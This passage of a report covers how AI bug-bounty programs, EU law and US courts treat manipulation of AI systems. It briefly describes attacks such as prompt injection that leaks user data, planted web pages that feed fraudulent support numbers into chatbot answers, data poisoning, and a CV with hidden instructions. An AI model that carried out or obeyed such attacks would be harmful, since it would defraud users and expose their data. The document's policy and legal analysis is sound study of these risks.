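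Google launched its AI Vulnerability Reward Program on 6 October 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, direct "content-based safety concerns" to the feedback button inside each product. They say the button records details that staff need to diagnose the problem, such as the model version and the user's context. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the program excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks as content issues but covers attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data. It also covers injecting web code into a Google site to create a convincing phishing page, if the code persists and affects other users. A false telephone number in an AI-written answer could also lead a customer to a criminal, but it would probably count as a content issue.

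Microsoft's undated *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems* rates a prompt injection by its security impact. The rating is critical if the attacker can steal another user's data without that user clicking anything, and important if the user has to click. It classes content problems only as in or out of scope for investigation, "without severity ratings". Its list of content problems, which Microsoft says is incomplete, includes deliberately misleading information, hate speech and encouragement of self-harm, but has no specific entry for dangerous medical advice or financial fraud.

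Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 7 April 2026, offers rewards from $250 to $30,000 but typically pays nothing for content problems. Researchers can report these by choosing "AI derived harm" on a form. The program also excludes prompt injections with no security impact "on users other than the attacker".

The table applies these rules to three cases. The middle row is partly a matter of judgement, because none of the companies mentions false support numbers.

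| What the researcher reports | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes an assistant leak a user's data | Eligible for a safety reward if it works at least half the time | Eligible for a security reward | Eligible for a security reward |
| A planted page puts a false support number in an answer | Case by case | Probably product feedback | Probably "AI derived harm", with no reward |
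| A user makes the chatbot swear at them | Excluded | Product feedback | No reward |

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives two practical reasons for these limits. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, and it is hard to tell whether two reports describe the same jailbreak. The second problem matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. It would also arise with planted pages, since a researcher could report a thousand pages that all exploit the same weakness.

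But the first reason doesn't apply to planted pages, which affect people who have never dealt with the attacker. A feedback button is also a poor way to report a whole campaign, because it records one conversation, while the investigators of the "Dark Sourcery" support scams had evidence about hundreds of brands. Researchers also have more reason to look for flaws that earn a reward. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical findings to $172,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

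### Manipulation under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks", including risks to public health, elections, minors and consumer protection. They must also analyse how "intentional manipulation of their service, including by inauthentic use or automated exploitation" affects these risks, according to the text reproduced by the compliance company Prighter. That wording covers fake accounts that promote a dangerous product, even if nobody has broken into the platform. Article 35 requires companies to reduce the risks they have found.

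The European Commission has used the DSA in a case about a manipulated recommender. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election in December 2024, after reports that TikTok had amplified content supporting one candidate. The Commission then opened proceedings against TikTok, which according to the digital-rights group EFF cover the risk of "coordinated inauthentic manipulation" of its recommender. Blaming the manipulators would not be a complete answer, because the case is about whether TikTok managed that risk adequately.

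On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission also designated Reddit as a very large platform that day, so Reddit will have to assess manipulation too. This matters for chatbots because research agents often retrieve Reddit users' comments.

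The designation may not cover answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess, but this remains unsettled. A false number from a planted web page would fall under the search function, but a false medical claim learned from poisoned training data might not.

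The DSA could also improve the evidence about real attacks. Under Article 40, approved researchers can request company data to study systemic risks and the measures against them. They could ask how often ChatGPT retrieved known scam pages and how many people received the resulting answers, which nobody outside the company can currently measure.

These duties concern risks across a whole service, so one false answer doesn't prove a breach. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Under Article 54, a user can seek compensation only for a loss caused by the company's failure to meet its DSA duties.

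### The AI Act's duties and dates

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the providers of these systems must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

Annex III of the Act lists eight high-risk areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. It covers software that scores job applicants, so the provider would have to consider attacks like the CV with hidden instructions described earlier. An ordinary shopping recommender or general chatbot is usually not high-risk, even if it sometimes recommends a dangerous heater or gives bad medical advice. Software sold as a medical device can be high-risk under separate rules for regulated products.

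Lawmakers postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties in 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 delayed the Annex III duties by 16 months without changing their content. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, says the Act will take full effect in 2028.

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
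| Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them against attacks and protect them with adequate cybersecurity (Article 55) | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious (Article 50) | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of Annex III systems must protect them against data poisoning and similar attacks (Article 15) | From 2 December 2027 |
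| Providers of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, must do the same (Article 15) | From August 2028 |

For now, the AI Act gives little specific protection against planted pages or fake reviews. The duty already in force for general-purpose models covers the model and its infrastructure, but a false web page may exploit only the search software around the model.

A separate EU law, the 2024 Product Liability Directive, affects who pays for an injury and covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective product and a third party's act together cause an injury, the manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, but not money lost to a scam. It also doesn't treat information as a product, so a manufacturer could argue that a dangerous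 answer was only bad information, while the victim would argue that the software that selected it was defective.

### American courts on recommendations

In the United States, the main protection for online services is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It generally prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A service can lose this protection if it helped create or develop the information.

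The closest precedent for planted support numbers is *Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google* (2019). Locksmiths sued Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, alleging that the search engines listed fraudulent competitors and turned their false local addresses into points on a map. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Section 230 protected the companies because displaying the scammers' information in another form did not make it the companies' own.

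Courts disagree about recommendations. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family of a woman killed in a terrorist attack argued that YouTube had recommended videos from the Islamic State group. The Supreme Court disposed of the case without deciding whether Section 230 protected the recommendations. Two appeals courts later reached different conclusions:

- In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking "challenge". The Third Circuit held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not bar the mother's claims.
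- In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a man killed in the 2015 South Carolina church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the murderer. The Fourth Circuit held that arranging and ranking other people's posts was part of publishing them, so Section 230 barred her claims.

Neither case involved fake accounts. If fake accounts had raised the video in *Anderson* in the ranking, TikTok could have said that it was deceived, but under the court's reasoning the recommendation would still have been TikTok's own. Under the reasoning in *M.P.*, the ranking of the posts would probably have been protected either way.

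### American courts on chatbot answers

A chatbot writes its own sentences, which weakens the argument that somebody else provided the information. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it should not protect generative AI. A company could reply that an answer based on a retrieved page is only a longer version of a search result.

An attack could give the company a better defence than an accidental error, even though the customer loses the same amount. If a chatbot copies a fraudster's number from a planted page, the company can at least argue that an outsider provided it. The company can't make that argument if the model generated the same number by mistake.

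Victims face other obstacles besides Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had seen warnings about errors and had not believed the claim, and the host had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that the claim had harmed him. A traveller who believed a false number and lost money could more easily show belief and damage, but would still have to show that the company was at fault.

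In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a final ruling on liability.

The distinction between design and ideas comes partly from *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the information in the book was not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. A chatbot company could compare itself to that publisher, but a victim would reply that the company designed the software that chose a stranger's page and rewrote it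 as an answer.

### Is foreseeable manipulation a design fault?

Providers can reasonably blame the attacker, who intended the harm and usually broke the law. They also cannot block every attack, because prompt injection may never be fully fixed and output filters miss false numbers. If companies had to pay for every planted falsehood, they might refuse to answer useful medical questions or hide honest warnings written by individual customers.

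Critics reply that an attack can be both criminal and predictable. Fraudsters were planting fake support numbers in search results long before chatbots began to search the web. Under American negligence law, a company can generally still be liable for harm caused by a criminal if the crime was a foreseeable result of the company's carelessness. In product cases, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. That test doesn't require a company to stop every attack, but the company must have a good reason for leaving out an affordable precaution.

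Judge Learned Hand put the comparison into a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Courts rarely calculate these amounts, but an invented example shows how the formula would apply. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a year about support numbers, 0.2% of the answers contain a fraudster's number, and 5% of the people who receive one lose $400:

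1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.05 × $400 = $40,000

If checking numbers against a directory prevented 80% of these losses, it would save customers $32,000 a year. The company should add the check if it costs $15,000, but not if it costs $50,000. The cost should include the harm to small businesses whose genuine numbers the check would block.

The critics' case is therefore strongest for facts that a company can easily check, such as a bank's telephone number, and weaker for questions such as which heater is safest.

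Sometimes an organization other than the model's developer is best placed to act. A shopping site has the account and device records that can expose fake reviewers, and a university can remove a scammer's PDF from its own website. A business that deploys a chatbot can check what the chatbot says about the business. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. No attacker was involved in that case. If one had been, the airline could have blamed the attacker, but it could still have checked the chatbot's answer against its own fare rules more easily than the passenger could.
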